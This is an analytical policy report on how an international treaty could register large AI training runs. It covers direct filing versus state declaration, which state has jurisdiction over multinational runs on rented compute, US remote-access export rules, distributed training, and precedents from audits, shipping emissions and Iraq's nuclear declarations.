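The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign auditors. Auditors in China checked the accounts of about 200 of these companies, but the Chinese government did not let the board inspect those auditors fully, arguing that audit papers could contain state secrets. China's 2019 Securities Law also forbids foreign regulators from investigating on Chinese territory themselves, and forbids people from handing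 over securities documents abroad without approval.

The US Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. Under the act, a company could no longer be traded in the United States if the board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced this to two years. The board formally declared in December 2021 that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the two governments' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022. According to the board, the main terms were:

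- The board alone chooses which audit firms and which audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out. They may only view certain sensitive items, such as personal data, and not take copies.
- Inspectors can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying that the American side would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the board could decide what to inspect and see everything it asked for, while the Chinese government could say that no foreign authority was acting alone on its territory.

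More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. In those seven, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions, though this did not mean the companies' accounts were false. Eight audits were enough to reveal problems the board had been unable to look for during years of refusals. In December 2022, the board declared it had full access, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

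The agreement may not have exposed the papers that worried China most. Two weeks before the regulators signed it, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If they left because of what their audit papers contained, the remaining companies were the ones whose papers China was less worried about showing.

### Facts that a state may forbid companies to disclose

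Security objections are strongest when a report contains something an adversary could use. The location of a large data centre can help a saboteur. The number and type of chips in a Chinese cluster would show the United States how well its export controls were working. A government cannot take back such information once a foreign or international agency has it.

Several Chinese laws could prevent companies from filing directly with a foreign or international agency. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Article 36 might not apply to an international register, which is not obviously a law enforcement body, but other rules require a security review before "important data" leaves the country. The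 2023 version of the Anti-Espionage Law covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", and the law on state secrets, revised in 2024, also protects less sensitive official information known as work secrets.

Definitions this broad make it hard for a developer to know whether it may report a list of chips. A cautious company would ask the government first. It would then formally file its report directly with the agency, but only after officials had decided what the report could contain.

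Other countries have similar laws. A French law of 1968 prohibits companies from giving foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It exempts disclosures that treaties require, so an AI treaty could authorise the filings. Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. A notice listing dates and FLOP would probably contain no controlled technology, but training code could.

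Intelligence agencies might also ask developers to withhold information even where no statute requires it. For example, if a developer told its government that its model had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, an intelligence agency could ask the developer to restrict access to the findings and leave them out of anything it sent abroad.

A report on a training run that includes the developer's expected capabilities or test results could reveal that a model is unusually good at breaking ciphers. A government would want to remove such a passage before a foreign official read it. If the treaty let governments remove information without limit, a government could hide an entire run. A narrower exception would let governments withhold test results but never the developer's name, the dates or the FLOP.

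### Responsibility for filings the government has not seen

Suppose a developer tells the agency that a training run used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP when it used 1.7 × 10^26. The developer's government learns of the report only when other countries accuse the government of tolerating a violation. If the treaty holds the state responsible for the figure, the government bears the consequences of a report it had no chance to correct. That government has good reason to refuse direct filing or to insist on approving every report.

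The treaty could instead divide responsibility between companies and states, as the rules for seabed mining do. The Swiss agreement also divides it, with banks reporting directly to the IRS. The Swiss government promised to allow this reporting and to process requests about unnamed clients, but it did not certify each bank's figures.

It would also help if the developer sent the government a copy of the filing at the same time. The government could add a comment within, say, ten days, while the agency kept the developer's original. The government would lose some deniability, because it could no longer say that it had known nothing about the run.

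### Rivals inside the agency

American officials would not want Chinese staff to read OpenAI's plans, and Chinese officials would object just as strongly to American staff at a register of Chinese data centres. There is precedent for this fear. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That December, the UN replaced the inspection body, which had borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, with one that employed its inspectors directly.

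Influence can also come from votes and money. WAICO's Council tries to decide by consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of all members. With 29 members, 20 would form a quorum and 14 could carry a decision, although Magliveras puts the number at 13. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so at first two members could form a quorum. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the Council approves and the contribution does not distort the organisation's aims. American developers would be unlikely to file with a body that has these rules, its headquarters in Shanghai and no American member.

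In the cases that *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes, governments used their influence more often to protect an ally than to persecute a rival. After inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 although other parties wanted to keep it. These cases suggest that an AI agency might be too weak to punish the United States or China, but they do not show that it would treat their developers unfairly. A developer's plans could still leak to a rival government without any vote.

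### Terms that have made direct access acceptable

The agreements on bank accounts, audits and nuclear safeguards contain terms that an AI treaty could adopt:

| Worry | Term | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign public power | National law authorises the filing in advance | Switzerland's permission under Article 271 |
| Foreign public power | National officials attend interviews but cannot choose what inspectors examine | The audit agreement of 2022 |
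| Security | Inspectors read sensitive items without copying them | The audit agreement of 2022 |
| Security | Sensitive design information can stay on the state's premises if the agency can examine it there | The IAEA's model agreement |
| Unseen filings | The company tells its government about each filing | Euratom |
| Rival influence | A state can refuse individual inspectors | The IAEA's model agreement |

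The right to refuse inspectors needs a limit, because a state that rejected every candidate could stop inspections. Under the IAEA's model agreement, if repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head refers the matter to its board.

Switzerland's two-stage system could also work for training runs. Developers would send a short, fixed set of facts directly to the agency, such as their name and the run's dates, FLOP and sites. The agency would request anything more through the government, which would have to answer within days and could not withhold the original facts. This deadline would have to apply from the start, so that the second stage did not begin five years late, as it did for the IRS.

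Reciprocity would matter more between the United States and China than it did in the earlier disputes. Neither is likely to let inspectors question its developers unless the other accepts the same terms. In the bank and audit disputes, the United States got its way by threatening to reduce payments or end stock market listings. It has no similar leverage over Chinese developers that raise money and find customers at home. An AI agency would also have to persuade the United States to cooperate.

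## Which state answers for a multinational developer or a run on rented computers

The United States and China could agree on terms for inspecting each other's developers and still disagree about which developers and training runs those terms cover. A company can be incorporated in one country, make its decisions in another and train its models on rented computers in several more.

### One run and five rules

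Suppose a developer incorporated in the United States trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its Irish subsidiary signs the contract to rent computers from a Dutch cloud provider, and engineers in London direct the run. The provider's data centres perform 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in the United States, 0.7 × 10^26 in Norway and 0.4 × 10^26 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

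A treaty could assign the run to a state in at least five ways:

| The run belongs to the state where | State in the example | Size that state would count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The computers stand | United States, Norway, UAE | 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 × 10^26 |
| The developer is incorporated | United States, or Ireland if the contracting company counts as the developer | 2 × 10^26 |
| The people who control the developer take their decisions | United States | 2 × 10^26 |
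| The cloud provider is incorporated | Netherlands | 2 × 10^26, if the provider knows that it is one run |
| The staff who direct the run work | United Kingdom | 2 × 10^26 |

If each state counts only the computation on its own territory, all three parts fall below the threshold, and a run twice the reportable size goes unreported. The treaty could instead require each host state to report its share of any run whose worldwide total exceeds the threshold. Norway would then have to report its 0.7 × 10^26, but it could learn the total only from the developer, the provider or the other two governments.

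Applying several rules at once can make more than one state responsible for reporting the same run. If a treaty covers "any entity within its jurisdiction", as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, then the United States, Ireland, Norway and the UAE may all have to report the run. Under all five rules, six states could declare it, and anyone who added up the declarations would count the run six times and get 12 × 10^26 FLOP. Overlapping duties can also leave the run unreported, because each government may expect another to report it.

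The rules differ in what they let a government do. A host state can count chips, admit inspectors and order a data centre to cut off a customer. The state from which a developer is controlled can question the managers who decided on the run and demand figures for all the sites. The provider's state has authority over a company that can see several sites at once, but this does not help when developers own their data centres. Staff location is the weakest basis, since engineers can direct a run from anywhere with an internet connection and may be spread across several countries. It matters mainly when an agency wants to interview them.

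Some projects are already divided this way. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for computing capacity in Narvik, Norway, from a joint venture of the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. Microsoft can use the capacity itself or sell it to its cloud customers. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 is to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

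The US government also has some control over the Gulf sites because it licenses the chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, with conditions on security and reporting. If each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that, 35,000 of them would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. The UAE could therefore host a reportable run on its own, and the United States would know about the hardware even though it was not the host.

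### What a company's nationality settles

International law normally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which the International Court of Justice decided which government could bring a claim for a company that another state had allegedly harmed. The company was incorporated in Toronto and supplied electricity in Spain, and Belgians owned most of its shares. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders.

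The Court dismissed the claim. Only Canada could protect the company, because it was incorporated under Canadian law and had its registered office in Canada. This was true even though Canada had stopped pursuing the matter. The judges worried that if shareholders' governments could sue too, several states might bring competing claims over one injury. The same concern is a reason to make a single state answer for a training run.

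However, the judgment deals with a state's right to protect a company, while a reporting treaty needs a rule on which state must supervise one. The judgment also treats every company in a group separately. A parent incorporated in the United States is American and its subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is Irish, even if managers in California make all the subsidiary's decisions. A large technology group can have hundreds of subsidiaries, and setting up another takes a few days. If incorporation alone decided which state had to report, a developer could choose its supervisor by choosing which subsidiary signed the contract.

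Many shipowners have long registered their ships abroad, in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. The state of registration has the main duty to enforce safety rules. Because some of these states did so poorly, port authorities began to inspect foreign ships in their harbours, and European countries have coordinated these inspections since 1982. For AI, the state hosting the computers could similarly check runs when the developer's home state is lax.

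The UN's International Law Commission proposed an exception to the incorporation rule in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. Under the exception, a company counts as a national of another state if people from that state control it, it has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. An American developer's Irish subsidiary would count as American if it existed only on paper, but one with a few hundred employees in Dublin would remain Irish, even if its parent made every decision about training.

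A rule based on control avoids this result but can also be disputed. Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China still claimed authority over the company, and its commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. A treaty would need to determine a developer's home state as of a set date, such as the day the run begins, and provide a quick way to settle disputes over which state that is.

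### What a single filing would leave open

If the developer files directly with the agency, the register shows one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of three partial ones. This works only if the treaty requires the right company to file. The managers of the Irish subsidiary may know little beyond the price and the number of hours they have rented. If two developers train a model jointly, the treaty also has to specify which of them files.

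The agency would still need separate permission from the United States, Norway and the UAE to enter the buildings in each country. If the UAE refused, inspectors could still examine 80% of the declared computation, which would be enough to confirm that the run was reportable. They could not confirm the remaining 20%, or rule out that the Emirati site had done more than the developer declared. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors approve a run at "the training facility", in the singular. For a run across three facilities, the drafters would have to decide whether inspectors must be at every site before training can start at any of them.

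A state can obtain records from abroad more easily than it can enter a building there. In 2013, American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company fought the demand up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control wherever they store it. On the same principle, a reporting statute could make the American parent produce its logs from Norway, but it could not authorise American officials to search the Norwegian data centre, because a state may not use its police powers on another state's territory without that state's permission.

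Penalties have the same problem. The United States can fine the parent or prosecute its managers. Ireland can fine the subsidiary, which may own little besides the rental contract. Norway can order the data centre to stop serving the customer, but this would interrupt only 35% of the run, and the developer could move that part elsewhere. If all three states acted, the developer might face several penalties for one false filing. Direct filing therefore needs a rule on which state punishes the developer and when another may step in.

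The choice is harder if the United States stays outside the treaty, because nobody could then compel the parent company through its home state. Norway and the UAE could still make filing with the agency a condition of large rentals on their territory, and Ireland could impose the duty on the subsidiary. The developer would then report the run if it preferred disclosure to losing access to those computers.

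### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays, and which chips the customer has rented and for how long. It can measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data enters and leaves the building, and it can see which internet addresses the data comes from and goes to. It normally does not read the customer's code or data, and newer chips can encrypt data during processing so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The provider therefore cannot calculate a run's FLOP exactly, and it may not know whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users.

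In the example, the provider would record about 49 million chip-hours at its Norwegian site if the site used Nvidia H100s. The chips actually ran at 40% of peak speed and performed 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but at full speed they could have performed 1.75 × 10^26 in the same chip-hours. The provider therefore cannot tell from its bills whether the work crossed the threshold.

Having providers report chip-hours would be simpler, because they know that figure. Suppose a provider had to report every customer that used more than 10 million H100-hours at one site within 100 days, which is about 4,200 chips in constant use. All three parts of the run in the example would be reported, since they used roughly 63, 49 and 28 million H100-hours. To stay under the limit, the developer would have to split the run among at least 14 sites. The rule would also cover companies that only serve finished models to users,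 so the agency would need to ask many customers what they were using the chips for.

Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. He also mentions a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would have to respond within a set time. A late response would suggest the chip was busy with an undeclared run. This would protect the customer's secrets, because the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, but it would not show that the Norwegian and American parts of a run belonged together.

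The parts of a run are difficult to connect if the developer uses several providers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a run into smaller jobs that different cloud companies perform in parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below the limits in money-laundering rules. Traffic between the sites could reveal the split, but Kryś and his colleagues think it would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. Competing providers would hesitate to exchange customer lists, so an international agency that received reports from all of them would be better placed to compare the reports.

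Customer identification ("know your customer") rules are meant to establish who is behind a contract. Joe Biden's executive order on AI would have required American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers identify such customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when Donald Trump revoked the order a year later. In a case like the example, an American provider would have had to report the Irish subsidiary as a foreign customer, even though the developer was American.

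Resale adds companies between the data centre and the developer. A provider may rent 20,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them to a subsidiary, which uses them for its parent. The provider knows only the reseller unless the contract requires the reseller to identify the subsidiary and its parent. Ownership is also hard to check. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to its ownership register, so a foreign provider cannot assume that the US government has a current record of who owns a small American customer.

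### The American rule on remote access

The United States has faced these problems because Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese customer could therefore rent time at a data centre in Singapore on chips that Nvidia was not allowed to ship to China.

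Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the guidance reminded exporters that a licence is required if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. This requirement dated from November 2023.

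In November, the US government extended the same test to rented chips. The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

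The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main terms:

- Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain customers.
- The customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is on that list.
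- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.
- "Linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, count together.
- The duty also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers after it has received the chips.
- Data centres that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

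Since one H100 counts as 15,824 units, the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40% of peak, they would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about a fortieth of the reporting threshold in the example. The rule therefore applies to customers whose rented chips could not train a frontier model.

Two of its ideas would be useful in a reporting treaty. One is to look at the ultimate parent company rather than the subsidiary that signs the contract. The other is to count linked data centres together, even when they are in different countries. In the example, the provider's three sites would probably count as one if it ran them as a single system. It is less clear whether the definition would cover sites that belonged to three unrelated providers and were linked only by the customer.

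The rule regulates the supply of chips and does not produce a record of training runs. It also depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer that hides its parent may escape it. An earlier rule, in force since 15 January 2026, comes closer to a customer register. It permits case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China, subject to customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (*Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*).

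These lists go to the US government, which uses them against its rivals. China would hardly accept an international register that identified Chinese developers and left out American ones, but an international agency could ask for similar information about every large customer. The November rule would not cover the American developer in the example, because it applies only to customers from the listed countries.

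### Training across distant sites

The example assumes that computers in three countries can train one model. In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every small batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train on many batches before the sites combine their results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one such method, DiLoCo, which can reduce the exchange of data about 500-fold with a small loss of quality.

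A site that sends an update for a model with 10^12 parameters, at 4 bits per parameter, has to transmit 4 × 10^12 bits. This takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a connection of 5 gigabits per second. Pausing that long after every batch would make training far too slow, but the delay is tolerable if the site sends an update only every few hours.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many participants contribute computers and no central body is in charge. Frontier developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centres, although neither has said how far apart they were. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions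 over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% in the team's tests, compared with 64.4% for the conventional method.

Companies may have a legitimate reason to spread a training run across several sites, because one site may not have enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build larger single sites first. Most of the dozen sites could be in one country. A regulator should therefore not treat a run in several countries as evidence of evasion, although a developer could use the same methods to stay below national thresholds.

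The American draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how a treaty's wording can fall behind the technology. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or are networked to work together. Google's four regions would fail the speed test and count as one cluster only under the last condition, which an inspector can confirm only by finding out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but not take part in a larger run. This would work without access to the code, but inspectors would have to install and guard the limits at every site.

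Decentralised runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the frontier. The largest active network it found performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second and would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who could join and leave without permission. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model that achieved about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre.

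A model's parameter count does not show how much computation its training used, so these models may still be far below the reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small companies could collect enough chips to keep up that pace. Mueller, a critic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governing computation would require total control of distributed computing and is unrealistic. For now, that objection applies much more to small runs than to large ones.

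If a decentralised run did pass the threshold, all five rules would be hard to apply. Thousands of participants in dozens of countries might each contribute a few chips, and no company would have signed a contract for the whole run. But Kryś and colleagues note that no training system had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Usually some company still writes the software, chooses the data or pays the participants. A treaty could treat that company as the developer, and hold the publisher of the finished model responsible if there is no one else.

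Reinforcement learning adds a further complication, because the computers that generate a model's attempts at tasks can be far from those that adjust its parameters. Epoch AI reports that in one decentralised run, INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those adjusting parameters. If the Emirati site in the example only generated attempts, its operator could truthfully say it was running a model, not training one. The run would still exceed the threshold without that site's 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but a run that used a larger share of its computation to generate attempts might not.

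### Comparing the remedies

The treaty could make one lead state declare the whole run. Under a similar rule in international tax reporting, multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million report their business in each country every year to the tax authority of the parent company's state, which shares the report with the other countries concerned. If the parent's state does not require the report or fails to share it, a subsidiary's state can demand it instead. In the example, the United States would report 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and if it did not, Ireland or a host state would report it instead.

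A lead state may be lenient with a company that employs many of its citizens. EU data protection law also gives one national authority the lead, and for many American technology companies this is the Irish authority, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In December 2020, the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Authorities in other countries objected, the European Data Protection Board told the Irish authority to reconsider, and in 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. The other states in an AI treaty would need a comparable right to challenge the lead state's declaration.

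**Every state involved could have a duty to declare the run.** The law of the sea uses this approach for deep-sea mining. If a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor its application. For training runs, this would mean that a run was still declared if one government failed to act. It would cost more, and some states would have little to add. The Netherlands, for example, could learn about the run only by asking the provider.

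The common identifier used to match a developer's report with a state's would also show that six declarations concern the same training run. It would not help if the developer never applied for an identifier or obtained a separate one for each subsidiary.

**Aggregation across affiliates.** Everything that companies under common control contribute to a model would count towards one total. Ownership tests can reach very far. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities. Six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, the US government suspended the extension. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government renewed it. Developers could also avoid a fixed percentage test by holding 49% of a partner, so the treaty should add a test of who controls the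 finished model.

The table compares the remedies in the original example and two harder cases.

| Remedy | One Irish subsidiary rents at all three sites | A different subsidiary rents at each site | The United States is not a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state | The United States declares the total | It does so if the parent reports for the group | A substitute state has to take over |
| Every state reports | Several declarations of one run | Host states may see only their own parts | Norway, the UAE and Ireland still report |
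| Common identifier | Links the declarations | Fails if each subsidiary gets its own number | Works if the host states require it |
| Aggregation | Adds the three sites | Adds the three subsidiaries' runs | Depends on ownership records from abroad |

No single remedy is enough when a developer operates through separate subsidiaries. A workable treaty would require the state that controls the developer to report the total, host states to report large uses of chips, and both reports to carry the same identifier. The agency would then add up the uses by affiliated companies. It would not need declarations from the provider's state or the state where the engineers work, although both should help with records and interviews on request.

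### What the treaty text must specify

The drafters would have to settle at least these points:

- **The developer.** This should be the company that decides on the run and controls the resulting model, whichever subsidiary signs the rental contract. Partners in a joint run should name one of them to file and remain jointly responsible if it does not.
- **One run.** The total should include all the computation that goes into a model, at every site and in later stages, and attempts generated for reinforcement learning. If one subsidiary stops at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and another continues training the same model, their figures should be added together.
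- **The responsible state.** The text should name the state of control, the date that fixes it, and the order in which other states take over. A substitute should have to act within days, because a 100-day run leaves no time for a long dispute over nationality.
- **Host states.** They need their own reporting limit in chip-hours, well below the equivalent of the FLOP threshold, and a duty to report even if they do not know what the customer is training.
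- **Providers and resellers.** Each should identify its customer and the customer's ultimate parent, keep the records for several years, and require the same of anyone to whom it rents capacity.
- **Inspection and records.** Every host state should admit inspectors to its part of the run, and the home state should make the developer produce logs from all sites.
- **Penalties.** One state should have the first right to punish a false filing. If it has not opened a case by a set deadline, a host state should be able to suspend the developer's use of computers on its territory.

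## Which channel gives the truer record and better access for inspectors

Even if a treaty names the right developer and the right state, the register can be wrong. How often it is wrong depends on what developers and governments gain by misreporting and how much inspectors can check without their help.

### Why a developer or a government would misreport

A developer may want to hide a run from rivals, who could bring forward their own releases, or from a regulator that could delay it. A rough calculation shows how strong the second motive can be. Suppose that a cluster of 50,000 chips costs €2 per chip-hour and that waiting for approval would leave it idle for 30 days:

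50,000 × 24 × 30 × €2 = €72 million

EU law allows a fine of up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Even at that maximum, the €72 million gain from hiding the run exceeds the expected fine as long as the chance of being caught is below 12% (72 ÷ 600). If the treaty requires only a notice, the chips never stand idle and most of that gain disappears. Developers therefore have more reason to lie to an agency that can stop a run than to one that only records it.

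Besides fines, managers' fear of prison and the risk that employees will talk may deter companies from false reporting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* of the verification report by Scher and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, says that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break laws. This is plausible, though it is a judgement and not a measurement.

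A government may want to protect a national champion, conceal a strategic programme, or avoid admitting that its regulator missed something. It usually faces no fine, and it can order several companies at once to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart therefore design their checks to withstand a well-resourced state, which is much harder than catching a company.

Companies and states may also exaggerate. A developer raising money may want its run to look bigger, and a government may inflate its figures if it expects a later treaty to base national limits on past use.

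A wrong record can take three forms:

- A false entry puts the run in the register with a wrong figure. The agency at least knows where to look, but it needs the developer's logs to correct the figure.
- An omission leaves the agency with nothing to question. It has to learn of the run from someone else.
- A late entry may be perfectly accurate and still useless, if it arrives after the run that other countries wanted to discuss.

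Direct filing should reduce delays and copying errors, but deliberate omissions are a problem for both channels.

### Ships that report through both channels

Shipping comes closest to a side-by-side test, because thousands of ships report their fuel use under two systems. One of them, run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is a form of state declaration. According to Thommessen's *IMO Data Collection System on fuel consumption*, a ship's owner or manager reports to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state checks the figures, or has a classification society (a private body that inspects ships) check them, and forwards them to the IMO.

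In the EU system, the shipping company has an accredited private verifier check its report and then submits it to the European Commission. Flag states and authorities in EU member states also receive reports, so this is not pure direct filing. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 82nd session* (2024) reports that the system covers around 13,000 ships a year.

| | IMO system | EU system |
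|---|---|---|
| First year of data | 2019 | 2018 |
| Ships | About 28,000 a year, of 5,000 gross tonnage and above | About 13,000 a year, mainly of the same sizes |
| Voyages | All voyages in the year | Voyages to, from and between ports in the EU, Norway and Iceland |
| Main contents | Fuel, distance, hours under way | Also emissions, cargo and transport work |
| Who checks the report | The flag state or a classification society | An accredited verifier, whom a national body supervises |
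| When the central body receives it | By the end of June | By the end of March |
| Publication | Figures for individual ships are confidential | Anyone can look up a named ship |

Lee and Bae (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Consistency between IMO DCS and EU MRV Systems*, matched 15,755 ships that had reported under both systems between 2019 and 2024. Average fuel use was 48.3 kg per nautical mile in the IMO data and 47.6 kg in the EU data, a difference of 1.4%. The gap in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of transport capacity shrank from 2.1% in 2019 to 0.6% in 2024.

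The close agreement between the two sets of figures is weak evidence that either is true. The company prepares both reports, presumably from the same fuel records, so an error in those records would appear in both. Lee and Bae also removed records with missing or implausible values, and statistical outliers, before comparing the rest. That made sense for studying how efficiently ships sail, but a test of accuracy would have to count those records.

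The two systems also cover different voyages. Cruise ships burn 8.5% less fuel per mile in the EU data, mainly because they sail about 10% more slowly on the voyages it covers. Panagakos and colleagues, cited by Lee and Bae, recalculated the EU indicators for 1,041 bulk carriers using worldwide voyages and found that counting only European voyages had distorted the indicators considerably.

Individual reports differ more than the averages do. The carbon dioxide measure averages 7.8 grams, and for 95% of the paired reports the EU figure was between 2.34 grams lower and 2.12 grams higher than the IMO figure. The two figures for one ship could differ by about 30% of the average, and nobody can tell from the data how much of that comes from different routes and how much from mistakes.

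Since 2024, shipping companies have had a motive to under-report to the EU, because they must buy emission allowances based on their EU reports, starting with 40% of their emissions for that year. If many had begun to understate their fuel use to the EU alone, the EU figures should have dropped relative to the IMO's. Instead, the gap narrowed. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one year, and a company that falsified its fuel records would have lowered both figures.

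The European Commission, which runs one of the two systems it was comparing, warned that any such system is open to undetected errors, fraudulent under-reporting and failed verification, but it did not estimate how often these occur. It called for an independent study of the IMO's data. It also reported that a growing share of companies' reports in its own system pass verification without revision, which could mean that the reports are better or that the verifiers are more lenient.

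The EU system is faster and more open. The Commission gets the reports about three months before the IMO does, and researchers can check a named ship's figures against its size, speed and route. CE Delft's *Ship Fuel Consumption Data* (2025) examined ways to give outsiders more access to the IMO data. But the IMO could publish its figures and require accredited verifiers without changing the channel. Shipping therefore shows that thousands of companies can file quickly with a body above the state, but not that direct filing makes their reports more truthful.

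### What Iraq left out

Shipping companies have modest reasons to lie, while Iraq had a very strong one. Its government also both operated the nuclear plants and wrote the declarations.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre south of Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in uninspected buildings on the same site. Iraq's declarations were largely correct but left out the most important activity.

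After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to reveal its nuclear programme and gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. Iraq's first declaration left out uranium enrichment. In June, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence tried to enter two military sites. At the second, they photographed lorries driving away with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. It handed over many more documents only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

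Direct filing would have changed nothing, because the people who would have filed worked for the government. The truth came from satellites, defectors and a right of access that followed a military defeat.

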